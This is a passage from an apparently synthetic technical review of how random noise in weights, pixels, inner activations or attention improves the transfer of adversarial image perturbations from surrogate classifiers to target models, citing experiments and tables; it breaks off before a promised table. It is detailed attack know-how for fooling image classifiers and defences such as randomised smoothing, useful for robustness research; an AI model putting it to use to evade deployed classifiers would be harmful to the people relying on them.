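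Even in a fully connected layer, weight noise and feature noise are equivalent only in the forward pass, which computes the loss. The attacker also needs the backward pass, which uses the layer's weights to propagate the gradient back to the image. Weight noise changes those weights, but noise added to the layer's output does not. In the linear example with $x = (3, 4)$, noise of strength $\sigma$ in $W$ and noise of strength $5\sigma$ on the hidden layer give $f$ the same distribution, but only the weight noise changes the input gradient.

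The discrepancy arises because the noise strength $\sigma\lVert a\rVert$ depends on the image. An attacker would recover the same average gradient as with weight noise by differentiating through this strength, but not by adding noise of a fixed strength, which is the usual form of activation noise.

### What a change of covariance leaves unexplained

A different covariance does not by itself explain better transfer. For noise with mean zero,

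$$\mathbb{E}[g + Je] = g + J\,\mathbb{E}[e] = g,$$

and the same holds for any other matrix in place of $J$. To first order, then, weight noise and gradient noise both leave the average gradient unchanged and differ only in how the individual draws scatter around it.

In a simplified attack, each step adds the noisy gradient itself, the gradient $g$ does not change as the image moves, and the perturbation has no size limit. After 50 steps, the image has moved by $50g$ plus the sum of the noise. If the target's loss is also linear over that distance, its expected increase does not depend on the noise's covariance, so structured noise would be no better than isotropic noise, and neither would beat the plain attack.

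This analysis differs from the real attack in at least three ways. The expansion omits second-order terms, which can change the average gradient. The attack uses the signs of the gradient or a rescaled gradient, rather than adding the gradient itself. Each step also changes the image at which the attacker computes the next gradient. Any of these differences could make weight noise helpful, but they need not all favour structured noise.

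### Smoothing the loss over nearby weights

If the attacker carries the expansion of the loss one order further and averages over the noise, the first-order term vanishes and a second-order one remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_e\left[L(x; y, w+e)\right] \approx L(x; y, w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_w(x).$$

$H_w(x)$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, and its trace is the sum of the loss's curvatures along each weight. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) gives this expansion for weight noise in training, but without the factor of ½. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) includes the factor in the corresponding formula for input noise. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) extends this kind of expansion to piecewise smooth functions, which include ReLU networks.

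Those works study training, where the weights are the thing being adjusted. An attacker adjusts the image, so the relevant step is to differentiate with respect to $x$, which gives an average gradient of

$$g + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla_x\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_w(x).$$

The extra term steers the attack towards images whose loss stays high, or rises, when the weights move. If an image's loss is high only at the surrogate's exact weights, any change of weights lowers it, so the curvature is negative and the term steers the attack away from that image. Attackers average over random networks in the hope of getting this smoothing. Gradient noise adds no such term, because the noisy gradient's average is exactly $g$ at every order.

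Gubri and colleagues measured a trace of 16,258 for the original surrogate, averaged over training images. At σ = 0.005, the formula then gives an average rise in loss of about 0.2, compared with the surrogate's loss of 0.945 on test images. By this rough estimate, the second-order term is not negligible at the noise strength RD uses.

The same paper's measurements can also be used to test the formula. At a distance of 100 from the average of LGV's weights, where the trace is only 1,837, the formula predicts a rise of 0.36, and the measured rise was 0.40. At the same distance from the original surrogate, it predicts a rise of 3.2, far below the measured loss of about 6.7, so higher-order terms must be large there. The formula should be more accurate for RD, which moves the weights only a quarter as far.

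These numbers describe the loss on ordinary images. They do not measure how the trace changes from one image to another near an adversarial example, which the attack depends on. Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics may also cancel part of the effect.

In the linear example, $f$ is linear in each individual weight, so the trace is zero and the average gradient stays at $(3,\, 0.1)$ even with independent noise in both $v$ and $W$. A ReLU network's scores are also linear in each individual weight if the batch-normalisation statistics are fixed and no unit switches on or off. The smoothing therefore comes from the curvature of the loss function and from units switching.

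Pixel noise and activation noise have second-order terms too. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) finds that averaging an attack over Gaussian pixel noise smooths both the gradient and the Hessian. For noise in hidden layers, *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) shows that the odd-order terms vanish on average, and that the leading remaining term depends on the curvature of the loss and on how strongly each layer affects the output. Second-order terms therefore distinguish weight noise from gradient noise, but not from pixel or activation noise.

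Changing the average gradient can reduce transfer as well as improve it. Jiang and Chen found that random resizing shifts the gradient by a similar amount on ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates. But resizing raised transfer by 14.9 percentage points from an ordinary ResNet-50 and lowered it by 9.9 points from an adversarially trained network. They suggest that resizing helps by averaging away noise in the ordinary network's gradient, while the shift does harm. They offer this only as a candidate explanation, and resizing is not Gaussian noise, so the effect of Gaussian noise may differ.

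### Signs and rescaled steps

The L-infinity attack uses only signs, and noise with mean zero can change the average of a sign even when it does not change the average of the gradient. If a gradient entry has size $|g_i|$ and the Gaussian noise on it has standard deviation $s_i$, Balles and Hennig give the probability that its sign survives as

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\sqrt{2}\,s_i}\right),$$

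where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows from zero. The average step is the full step times $2\rho_i - 1$. Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026), in *ZEMA*, build a training method on the same formula, using the spread of gradients across a batch of examples as the noise.

For gradient noise, $s_i$ is the same for every pixel, so the average step shrinks wherever the gradient entry is small. For weight noise, $\rho_i$ is, to first order, the share of nearby networks whose gradient at pixel $i$ has the same sign as the surrogate's. The attack moves a pixel steadily in one direction when most of these networks have the same sign there, and back and forth when they are split.

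In the linear example, with noise of standard deviation 1 in $v$, the noise on each gradient entry has a standard deviation equal to the entry itself, so both average steps are 68 per cent of the full step. Isotropic noise with the same total variance has a standard deviation of about 2.1 on each entry, which makes the average steps 84 per cent for the first pixel and 4 per cent for the second. Over 50 steps of a tenth of the budget each, an average of 68 per cent easily takes a pixel to its limit. If clipping is ignored, an average of 4 per cent moves the second pixel by only a fifth of the budget, while the random part of its movement has a standard deviation of about 0.7 of the budget, so the pixel ends up in a nearly random place.

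This is perhaps the most direct reason structured noise does better than isotropic noise, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because RD also helps under the L2 budget, where the attack does not use the sign of the gradient. The proportional improvement is larger there.

Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length, as the L2 attack does, is also nonlinear. Isotropic noise is symmetric around the direction of $g$, so the average rescaled step still points along $g$ but is shorter. Structured noise can change the direction of the average step. Take $g = (1, 1)$ and noise that is equally likely to add 3 to the first entry or subtract 3 from it. The noisy gradient is $(4, 1)$ or $(-2, 1)$, and after each is rescaled to length 1, their average is about $(0.04,\, 0.34)$. This average step points almost entirely along the second entry, which has no noise.

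Because the gradient has 150,528 entries, this tilt may well be tiny. If the noise is spread over many directions, every draw has nearly the same length, so dividing by that length causes almost no tilt. The tilt would matter only if a few directions carried most of the noise, and the first-order derivation does not show whether they do.

### Noise carried into later steps

The image keeps the movement that each step's noise caused, and the next gradient comes from that displaced image. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, worked out the consequences for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, in which each gradient is noisy because it comes from a small batch of data. Their argument carries over to an attack that takes plain gradient steps without signs or clipping. Write $y_k = x_k + \alpha g(x_k)$ for the place where a step without noise would have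 ended. With gradient noise $e_k$ the image is actually at $y_k + \alpha e_k$, and the next such place is

$$y_{k+1} = y_k + \alpha e_k + \alpha\nabla_x L(y_k + \alpha e_k).$$

Averaged over the noise, this update is a step up the loss smoothed over shifts of size $\alpha e_k$, so the range of the smoothing depends on both the step size and the noise. Gradient noise therefore acts like weak pixel noise one step later. Kleinberg and colleagues show that too little noise does not smooth away the poor optima, while too much turns the path into a random walk.

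So even isotropic gradient noise could in principle have helped, and the null result in 2022 suggests that this smoothing was too weak or in the wrong directions. It can have little effect in the L-infinity attack because each step is 0.4/255, so a flipped sign moves a pixel only 0.8/255 from where it would have been.

The direction of the carried noise matters as well. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared isotropic and structured noise of equal total variance in training. Starting from a minimum with Hessian $H$, they found that noise with covariance Σ raises the expected loss over a short time $t$ by about

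$$\frac{t}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma).$$

Training leaves a minimum more readily when the trace of the curvature matrix times the noise covariance is larger. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the total variance is 2. Isotropic noise gives a trace of 101, while putting all the noise in the sharp direction gives 200 and putting it all in the flat direction gives 2. With thousands of flat directions and only a few sharp ones, the gap between isotropic noise and noise in the sharp directions is far larger, because isotropic noise puts nearly all of its variance in the flat ones. In experiments on image classifiers, well-tuned isotropic noise did not match the noise that ordinary training produces.

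An attack climbs towards a maximum, so the signs are reversed, but the same reasoning applies. Gradient noise in the sharp directions would push the image off narrow peaks of the surrogate's loss. Pixel noise produces gradient noise that is strongest in those directions, since $H^2$ is largest where $H$ is most sharply curved. Weight noise does the same only if $JJ^{\top}$ is also large in those directions, which its derivation does not establish. Leaving narrow peaks would help transfer only if broader ones work better against the target.

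An attacker could separate the second-order smoothing term from the effects of scatter by computing two gradients per step, at the weights $w + e$ and $w - e$. Averaging them cancels $Je$ and keeps the smoothing term. Half their difference keeps $Je$ and cancels the smoothing term, so adding it to $g$ introduces structured noise without changing the average gradient. If attacks using the averaged gradient kept most of RD's gain, smoothing over nearby weights would be the likelier cause. If attacks using $g$ plus half the difference kept most of it, the shape of the noise would matter, as Gubri and colleagues propose.

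## Experiments with random weights and random pixels in one attack

An attacker can smooth the loss over nearby weights by averaging several noisy gradients at each step. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this with weight noise, and a later paper by most of the same group adds pixel noise. Together, the two papers come close to a side-by-side test of random weights and random pixels.

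### Treating the weights as a distribution

Ordinary training produces one set of weights. A Bayesian approach gives every possible set of weights a probability, which is higher for weights that fit the training data $D$ well. Statisticians call this distribution the posterior, $p(w \mid D)$. A Bayesian classifier averages the predictions of all these networks:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

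The attacker tries to make this average probability as small as possible for the true label. Nobody can compute the integral over millions of weights, so at each step the attacker samples $M$ new networks and takes an I-FGSM step that raises their average loss,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L(x'; y, w_j), \qquad w_j \sim p(w \mid D).$$

Lowering the average probability and raising the average loss are equivalent only for a single network, though Li and colleagues treat them as the same aim. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 to the true label of one image, and 0.4 each to that of another. The second image has the lower average probability (0.40 against 0.455), but the first has the higher average loss (2.36 against 0.92). Raising the average loss therefore favors attacks that fool some networks very thoroughly, even if others still classify the image correctly.

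The posterior also needs an approximation. The simplest is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $\hat{w}$, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. For an ordinary pretrained surrogate, this makes the attack essentially RD, except that it can sample the weights several times per step. The group argues that the attacker should explore all directions equally because nobody knows where the target's weights lie. This argument is loose, because a DenseNet has no position in the weight space of a ResNet. Experiments have to show whether the noise helps against such targets.

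### Weight noise on CIFAR-10

The first tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a budget of 4/255. The attack ran for 20 steps of 1/255. The table gives transfer rates in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Target | Fixed weights | Isotropic weight noise | Noise after fine-tuning | Noise after fine-tuning, with SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
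| VGG-19 | 37.51 | 52.30 | 78.80 | 85.10 |
| WRN-28-10 | 57.01 | 73.46 | 91.63 | 94.66 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 57.95 | 75.38 | 92.98 | 94.95 |
| DenseNet-BC | 52.84 | 69.55 | 90.22 | 92.75 |
| PyramidNet-272 | 12.70 | 19.61 | 41.50 | 48.93 |
| GDAS | 40.32 | 53.85 | 78.76 | 83.89 |
| Average | 43.06 | 57.36 | 78.98 | 83.38 |

Isotropic noise alone raises every rate by a relative 29 to 54 per cent. Gubri and colleagues found relative gains of 25 to 41 per cent for RD under the same kind of budget, so the effect also holds for a different dataset, a different surrogate and mostly different targets.

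The gain depends on σ. As σ approaches zero, the attack becomes I-FGSM. Without fine-tuning, the best value was 0.012. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the group later used 0.006, which moves the weights about 30 units from their starting point. RD's tuned value of 0.005 moves them 25 units, so the two groups settled on nearly the same strength. Noise of roughly this size reduces a network's accuracy only slightly. At σ = 0.009, the least accurate of 100 networks sampled around the ResNet-18 classified 90.59 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for the network at the centre.

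### Fine-tuning and SWAG

The pretrained weights need not be the best centre for the noise. Ideally, the attacker would train the surrogate further until its noisy copies classify well on average, but that means evaluating many copies at every update. Li and colleagues train against the worst nearby weights instead. To first order, the worst shift of length λ points along the gradient of the loss in the weights, so the fine-tuning minimises

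$$L(\hat{w}) + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla_w L(\hat{w})\rVert.$$

The second term penalises steep slopes, which steers training towards flat regions of the loss. After ten passes over the training data, average transfer rose from 57.36 to 78.98 per cent, a larger gain than the noise itself had produced. The attack still draws random weights, but the extra 21.6 points come from training the surrogate against one deliberately chosen direction, so they are weak evidence about the effect of random directions.

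The last column of the table uses noise from SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which saves the weights repeatedly during fine-tuning and fits a Gaussian to these snapshots. Their average becomes the mean and their spread becomes the covariance, so weights that varied more between snapshots get stronger noise. The full method also records how weights vary together, but Li and colleagues found that this made almost no difference. They kept only a separate variance for each weight and added a small amount of isotropic noise.

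SWAG adds another 4.4 points, which the group takes as a sign that a more general Gaussian may fit the distribution of target weights. This is possible, but SWAG also moves the centre to an average of many snapshots, and its fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times higher and a λ ten times smaller. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the shape of the noise.

### Adding pixel noise

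In the follow-up, Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the image as well. They give two reasons. Networks preprocess images in different ways, and an attack run on a different network would have built up a different perturbation by the same step. At each step the attacker draws $M$ networks and $S$ noise images and raises the average loss over every pairing:

$$\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{S} L(x' + e_k;\, y,\, w_j).$$

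Both numbers were 5, which makes 25 gradients per step. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 without fine-tuning, and the budget was 8/255. The attack ran for 50 steps on 5,000 ImageNet images that every network classifies correctly. Four of the ten targets were older convolutional networks, and four were vision transformers. The other two were ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, and Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention.

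I-FGSM had an average transfer rate of 20.47 per cent. Weight noise alone raised it to about 28.0 per cent, and weight and pixel noise together raised it to 45.09. Pixel noise alone also beat I-FGSM on all ten targets. With both kinds of noise, the rate rose from 44.52 to 82.86 per cent on VGG-19 and from 6.50 to 18.52 per cent on ViT-B.

Pixel noise therefore adds 17.05 points to an attack that already has weight noise, more than twice the 7.6 points that weight noise adds to the plain attack. This does not show which is stronger by itself, since the effects of the two kinds of noise may not be additive. The comparison may also favour pixel noise because of the number of gradients averaged. If the weight-noise attack used five networks per step and no pixel noise, it averaged five different gradients, while the combined attack averaged 25.

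Weight noise also did unusually poorly here. In the first paper's ImageNet experiment, under the same budget, it added a total of 97 points across four targets (VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception v3 and a DenseNet). In the follow-up, it added only 76 points across ten targets, which included the same four architectures. The follow-up took its pretrained networks from a different software library, so the ResNet-50 surrogate had different weights. If that is the cause, the benefit of weight noise varies a good deal even between surrogates with the same architecture.

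The group also improved on isotropic noise for the pixels by taking the mean and variance at each pixel from the perturbations that the attack had already passed through, and multiplying the variances by 100. Average transfer rose from 45.09 to 56.39 per cent without any fine-tuning. As with SWAG, the change affects both the centre of the noise and its shape.

### Why noise works before the gradient and not after it

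Unlike the gradient noise that failed in 2022, pixel noise changes the average gradient, which probably matters more than its structured covariance. Suppose the surrogate's loss along one pixel is

$$L(u) = -u + 2\sin u,$$

a steady downward slope with a ripple on it. At $u = 0$ the slope is $-1 + 2 = 1$, so the plain attack raises the pixel. Averaging over Gaussian pixel noise multiplies the ripple by $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$. With σ = 1.5 that factor is 0.32, the average slope becomes −0.35, and the attack lowers the pixel. If the target shares the slope but not the ripple, lowering is the right move. Gradient noise would leave the average slope at 1.

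The noise has to be large enough to smooth the ripple. Without fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in their first paper, that is almost 13/255, so a typical draw moves a pixel further than the attack is allowed to. In 2022, the sign flips caused by gradient noise displaced a pixel by at most 0.8/255 per step, about a sixteenth as far.

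### Twenty-five gradients against one

Over 50 steps, the combined attack computes 1,250 gradients, while I-FGSM computes 50. Computing 25 gradients per step would not help I-FGSM, because gradients of the same network at the same image are identical. So the comparison shows that noise helps, but it overstates the noise's efficiency.

In the follow-up's comparison, the random resizing attack of Xie and colleagues averaged 44.47 per cent on the same ten targets, against 45.09 per cent for weight and pixel noise together. Resizing needs only one gradient per step, so an attacker with limited computing power would do better to resize the image than to add Gaussian noise to the weights and pixels, at least with this surrogate.

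Li and colleagues found that sampling more networks and more noise images per step increased transfer, with and without fine-tuning. This suggests that noise helps by smoothing the gradient rather than through the scatter of individual gradients. Averaging over more draws reduces that scatter, so if the scatter were what helped, transfer should have dropped.

Averaging 25 noisy gradients also helped the one-step version of the attack, raising its transfer rate from 21.23 to 28.16 per cent, with gains on every target. A single step has no later draws and no noise carried over from one step to the next, so neither can explain the gain. Smoothing therefore explains these results better than the structured scatter that Gubri and colleagues proposed for RD. It may not fully explain RD itself, which took only one draw per step.

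### Flatness in the weights and flatness in the pixels

The follow-up also extends the fine-tuning. To the penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, it adds one on the slope with respect to the pixels, and each penalty has its own strength λ. The table shows some of the 30 combinations of strengths the group tried, with average transfer rates over the ten targets in per cent. Every attack in the table also used noise in both weights and pixels.

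| Strength for weights | Pixels: 0 | Pixels: 0.5 | Pixels: 1 | Pixels: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.66 | 71.22 | 74.33 | 66.00 |
| 0.5 | 54.24 | 73.78 | 75.60 | 67.51 |
| 1 | 55.58 | 72.81 | 75.20 | 65.84 |

Fine-tuning with both penalties off raises the surrogate only from 45.09 to 47.66 per cent. Flattening the loss in the weights adds at most 7.9 points to that, while flattening it in the pixels adds 26.7. Doing both adds only 1.3 points more than flattening it in the pixels alone, so for this surrogate the pixels alone can provide nearly all the benefit of flatness.

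This result is some evidence against the idea that weight space is special, though it concerns how the attacker trains the surrogate, not random noise during the attack. Li and colleagues point out that penalising the pixel slope resembles adversarial training. A penalty of strength 1 corresponds to a shift with an L2 norm of 1, which is less than 1/255 per colour value when spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values. The surrogate is thus learning to withstand very weak adversarial examples, which could change the patterns it relies on as well as the flatness of its loss.

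More flatness does not always improve transfer. At a pixel strength of 10 with no weight penalty, transfer to the ordinary targets falls back to 47.43 per cent. Against five adversarially trained targets, however, transfer keeps rising, from 10.86 per cent with no penalties to 14.11 at strength 1 and 22.72 at strength 10. The best surrogate seems to be about as robust as its target.

The biggest gain in the follow-up fits this pattern. It was against randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The first paper's attack, which randomises only the weights, fooled a ResNet-50 with this defence 26.76 per cent of the time, and the full new attack fooled it 85.04 per cent of the time. A surrogate trained and attacked with changes to its pixels has much in common with a target that adds noise to its input.

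### Pixel noise as a change of network

Attacks from 2025 and 2026 sample around the image in more elaborate ways. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, describes pixel noise as a way to obtain new networks. Their hypothesis space is the set of all functions that turn an image into class scores. If $f$ is the surrogate and δ is a fixed noise image, then $f(x + \delta)$ is another function in that set, and so is $f$ applied to a resized or otherwise transformed image.

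For pixel noise, this is more than a manner of speaking. If the first layer computes $Wx + b$, then

$$W(x + \delta) + b = Wx + (b + W\delta),$$

so adding δ to the pixels has exactly the same effect as changing the first layer's biases, the constants it adds to its outputs. (In a convolutional layer, the bias would have to differ from one position in the image to another.) Since the two functions are identical, so are their gradients. Gradient noise fits the same scheme less comfortably. It amounts to adding a random linear term $e^{\top}x$ to the loss, and that term has no connection with anything the network learned.

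Guo and colleagues argue that the targets lie near the surrogate in hypothesis space, so sampling the surrogate's neighbours approximates sampling the targets. But they measure the distance between two networks as the difference in their average loss, which makes any two good classifiers close, even if they have completely different weaknesses. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect neighbours made with pixel noise to resemble the targets, and the only support for the attack is its results.

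The attack, OPS (Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimisation), draws several noise images at each step, with maximum sizes from half the budget to three times the budget. It combines each noise image with several random transformations and averages all the gradients. With five noise images and five transformations, plus one gradient at the unmodified image, a step takes 26 gradients, almost the same as in the combined attack of Li and colleagues. OPS fooled a vision transformer 58.7 per cent of the time with images made using a ResNet-18 under a budget of 16/255. Using ten noise images and ten transformations raised this to 71.2 per cent, and using thirty of each, which takes 901 gradients per step, raised it to 76.3 per cent.

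It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the noise, because every noisy gradient in these tests also involved a transformation. The group varied the numbers of noise images and transformations from 1 to 30 each. On images, it made little difference which of the two they increased for a given amount of computation. On 3D point clouds, which represent a shape as a set of points, extra noise helped more than extra transformations, perhaps because most of the transformations were similar rigid movements.

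Other attacks in the same comparison suggest that the transformations account for much of the attack's success on images. Three attacks that sample random noise around the image without transforming it, VMI, GRA and PGN, fooled the transformer between 28.3 and 32.5 per cent of the time, while four that rely on transformations fooled it between 41.1 and 56.1 per cent of the time. These attacks differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide. When computation is limited, simple random resizing beats OPS. Guo and colleagues attribute this to most of the transformations in OPS being less effective than resizing.

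### Sampling along the attack's own perturbation

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation*, Mi, Zhong and Li also use random sampling, but they build the samples from the attack's current perturbation δ. At each step, they set a random 95 per cent of δ's entries to zero, multiply the rest by 35 and add the result to the original image. They average the gradients at 20 such images and use the average to update the unmodified δ.

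Suppose the attack has so far raised one colour value by 4/255. In about one random sample out of 20, the gradient is computed at a point where that value is 140/255 above the original, and in the other 19 at a point where it equals the original. The average shift is 7/255, so the samples lie, on average, 1.75 times as far along the attack's path as the current image. Colour values that the attack has hardly changed receive hardly any noise.

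To compare this with ordinary random sampling, Mi and colleagues took four attacks that add uniform random noise around the current image and replaced that noise with their own samples. All four attacks already used a better starting direction from the same paper, which alone had raised their rates by 4.0 to 13.4 points. Replacing the noise raised average transfer from a ResNet-50 to nine targets by a further 2.0 to 4.3 points, so sampling along the path helps, but less than the better starting direction. VMI, the weakest of the four attacks, transferred slightly less well to two of the transformers after the change.

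The group tested multipliers from 5 to 50, each with many masking ratios, and the results give some idea of why the new samples work. On convolutional targets, the best ratio for every multiplier put the average sample between 1.25 and 2.5 times as far out as the current perturbation. That distance seems to matter more than the exact multiplier. No setting doubled the current perturbation without masking, so the tests do not show how much the random masks contribute.

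One ablation isolates random noise, but only at the start of the attack. The first step has no perturbation to mask, so the attack uses an initial one to compute its first gradient and then discards it. Starting from random noise instead of nothing changed the average success rate from 64.6 to 64.5 per cent on convolutional targets, from 50.1 to 49.2 on transformers and from 53.3 to 52.9 on adversarially trained networks. Starting from directions computed from the surrogate's gradients raised the rate on convolutional targets to more than 82 per cent, and mixing random noise into one of these directions lowered it by about four points. Noise in one step out of ten is unlikely to smooth anything, so this result is compatible with the gains from pixel noise that an attacker redraws and averages at every step.

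## Experiments with random noise in a network's inner layers

Adding noise to the pixels has the same effect as changing the first layer's biases, but only in ways that some change of pixels could produce. An attacker who adds noise to that layer's output can change the biases in any way, and can also choose a deeper layer. Wang and colleagues based their 2024 feature augmentation attack, FAUG, on this idea. FAUG is the closest published method to the condition missing from the 2022 experiment, which is independent Gaussian noise on an inner layer.

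### Gaussian noise in one layer

The attacker picks one layer of the surrogate and adds fresh Gaussian noise with mean zero to its output at every step. Each step still takes a single gradient. The underlying attack is the momentum version of I-FGSM, which follows the signs of a running total of gradients:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1}.$$

Wang and colleagues set μ to 1, so every past gradient counts equally and the total at the last step combines ten draws of noise. RD did not average over noise draws in this way.

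The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a maximum perturbation of 16/255 and ten steps of 2/255. Each of eight networks served as the surrogate, with the other seven as targets. The table gives average transfer rates as percentages.

| Surrogate | Momentum attack | FAUG | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.57 | 61.64 | 6.07 |
| DenseNet-121 | 57.71 | 67.51 | 9.80 |
| VGG-19 | 44.06 | 55.14 | 11.08 |
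| ResNeXt-50 | 51.84 | 59.19 | 7.35 |
| Visformer-S | 63.79 | 71.06 | 7.27 |
| PiT-B | 57.70 | 63.00 | 5.30 |
| ViT-B/16 | 45.19 | 47.94 | 2.75 |
| Swin-B | 43.27 | 54.16 | 10.89 |

The last four surrogates are wholly or partly transformers. Transfer rises for all 56 pairs of surrogate and target, by 7.6 points on average. With Swin-B as the surrogate, success on the surrogate itself drops from 99.8 to 88.4 per cent while transfer improves by almost 11 points, as we would expect if the noise reduces overfitting.

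The paper's headline gain is much larger, at 26.22 points, but it is measured against an attack that blurs the gradient. From DenseNet-121, that attack transfers 16 points worse than the plain momentum attack. Random resizing also does suspiciously badly here, averaging 50.05 per cent against 52.39 for momentum alone. When Wang and colleagues ran both attacks from a ResNet-50 under common settings for their 2026 review, resizing clearly beat momentum (71.0 against 57.9 per cent on VGG-16, and 27.5 against 14.5 on ViT). They also complain that weak baselines are common in this literature. FAUG's lead over resizing is therefore doubtful, but this doesn't affect its lead over the same attack without noise.

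Activation noise adds less to attacks that already sample around the image. It raises VMI's transfer by only 2.6 points on average, for example. Pixel noise and activation noise seem to have partly the same effect. Using several surrogates at once does not reduce the benefit of activation noise in this way. When the group attacked all four convolutional networks together, the noise raised transfer to the four transformers from 62.25 to 73.88 per cent, so it contributes something that three extra architectures do not.

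### The layer and the strength of the noise

Adding noise at the wrong layer substantially reduces transfer. On ResNet-50, noise after the first convolution gave an average transfer rate of 61.87 per cent. Noise after the max-pooling layer, only a few operations later, gave 46.57 per cent, nine percentage points below the attack without noise. On Visformer-S, the worst layer gave 37.04 per cent, against 63.79 per cent without noise. A researcher who tested only one of these harmful layers could easily have concluded that feature noise hurts transfer.

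For the convolutional networks, the first layer was always the best place to add noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that this layer preserves edges and textures, and that noise there resembles a more efficient kind of input augmentation. The resemblance is only partial, because pixel noise can reach at most 19 per cent of the dimensions that FAUG's noise covers in a ResNet-50, whose first convolution turns 150,528 colour values into 802,816 outputs.

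The comparison of layers is flawed, though, because the group used noise with the same standard deviation at every layer of a network (0.3 for ResNet-50, although the main text once gives 3.0) and had tuned it at the layer that came out best. Activations differ in scale from layer to layer, so the same noise may be mild at one layer and overwhelming at another, and the layers that did badly may have needed weaker noise.

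Transfer from ResNet-50 kept improving as the noise strength increased to 0.3, the largest value tested on that model, so the best value may be higher. Transfer peaked at 0.2 for Visformer-S, 0.8 for ViT-B/16 and 0.6 for Swin-B. The shape of the noise distribution made little difference. On ResNet-50, uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3 reached 61.19 per cent, although its standard deviation is only 0.17. Dropout, which switches off random activations, reached 56.21 per cent, barely better than no noise.

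The paper mentions no separate images for tuning. Five of the eight best scores in its search over layers match the main results to two decimal places, so the group evidently chose the layers using the test images and the target models themselves, which a real attacker could not do. This probably matters little for convolutional surrogates, because the first layer always scored best. It matters more for transformers, because the best layer varied between models and a bad choice can lower the score far more than a good one raises it. The paper also reports two figures each for Visformer-S (71.06 and 74.24) and ViT-B/16 (47.94 and 52.74) at what should be the same settings, so the gain with ViT-B/16 could be anywhere from 2.75 to 7.55 points.

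The best layers to perturb differed in other experiments. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability*, replaced a random tenth of activations with their mean and mixed in features of the clean image. Their attack worked best when it left the first sixth of the layers unchanged. They also found that combining Ghost Networks with random resizing lowered average success against eight defended models from 43.1 to 33.5 per cent, although it helped against undefended ones. FAUG raised average success against seven defences from 56.91 to 58.99 per cent.

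### Random changes to attention

ViT-B/16 gained least from Gaussian noise, but other random changes inside it help far more. This transformer cuts the image into patches, and each layer has an attention map that sets how much every patch draws on every other. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) multiplied the entries of these maps by random weights in five of the network's layers, then applied softmax again so that each row still summed to one.

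The random weights range from −24 to 26, so they change the attention drastically. Suppose one patch receives half the attention in a row of 197 entries and the others share the rest equally. After the random weighting, that patch has more than half the attention in about a third of draws and almost none in about half.

With the same budget and number of steps as FAUG, this raised transfer from 51.6 to 82.1 per cent on other transformers and from 50.2 to 78.4 per cent on convolutional networks. Dropout in the same layers reached only 55.8 and 58.9 per cent. Randomness may not explain the whole gain, because the weighting also shrinks the gradients that flow back through the attention maps, and earlier work had found that cutting off those gradients helps by itself. Ren and colleagues tested this in the same five layers. Averaged over 13 networks, cutting the gradients raised success from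 50.9 to 60.6 per cent, and random weighting raised it to 80.3 per cent. Smaller gradients could therefore explain perhaps a third of the gain. A further control would be to apply the second softmax with all the weights set to 1. In the example above, that would reduce the favoured patch's share from 50 per cent to 0.8 per cent without any randomness.

In *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a random share of the attention scores to zero. As the share grew, transfer rose and then fell, and the best share depended on the target. Shuffling the attention maps between a layer's parallel heads at each step also helped, up to a point. They attribute both results to redundancy, meaning that the network computes much the same thing in several places and can lose some of that computation while still giving useful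 gradients.

### A random direction as the attacker's goal

One set of experiments seems to support the opposite conclusion. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, studied attacks that push a layer's activations along one fixed direction, which they call the directional guide.

Their attack has two stages. The attacker first runs I-FGSM for ten steps and records, at each one, how far the activations have moved from those of the clean image and how large the loss is. A linear regression then predicts the loss from the movement, and its coefficients form the guide $w$. In the second stage the attacker drops the original loss and maximises

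$$w^{\top}\left(a(x') - a(x)\right),$$

where $a$ is the surrogate up to the chosen layer. The guide stays the same throughout.

The group tested whether the direction matters by replacing the ten attack steps with ten random Gaussian perturbations, either of the pixels or of the activations, and fitting the regression to those. The surrogate was a ResNet-50, and the ten targets were convolutional networks that classified all 5,000 clean images correctly. The table gives average transfer rates, in per cent, for three budgets.

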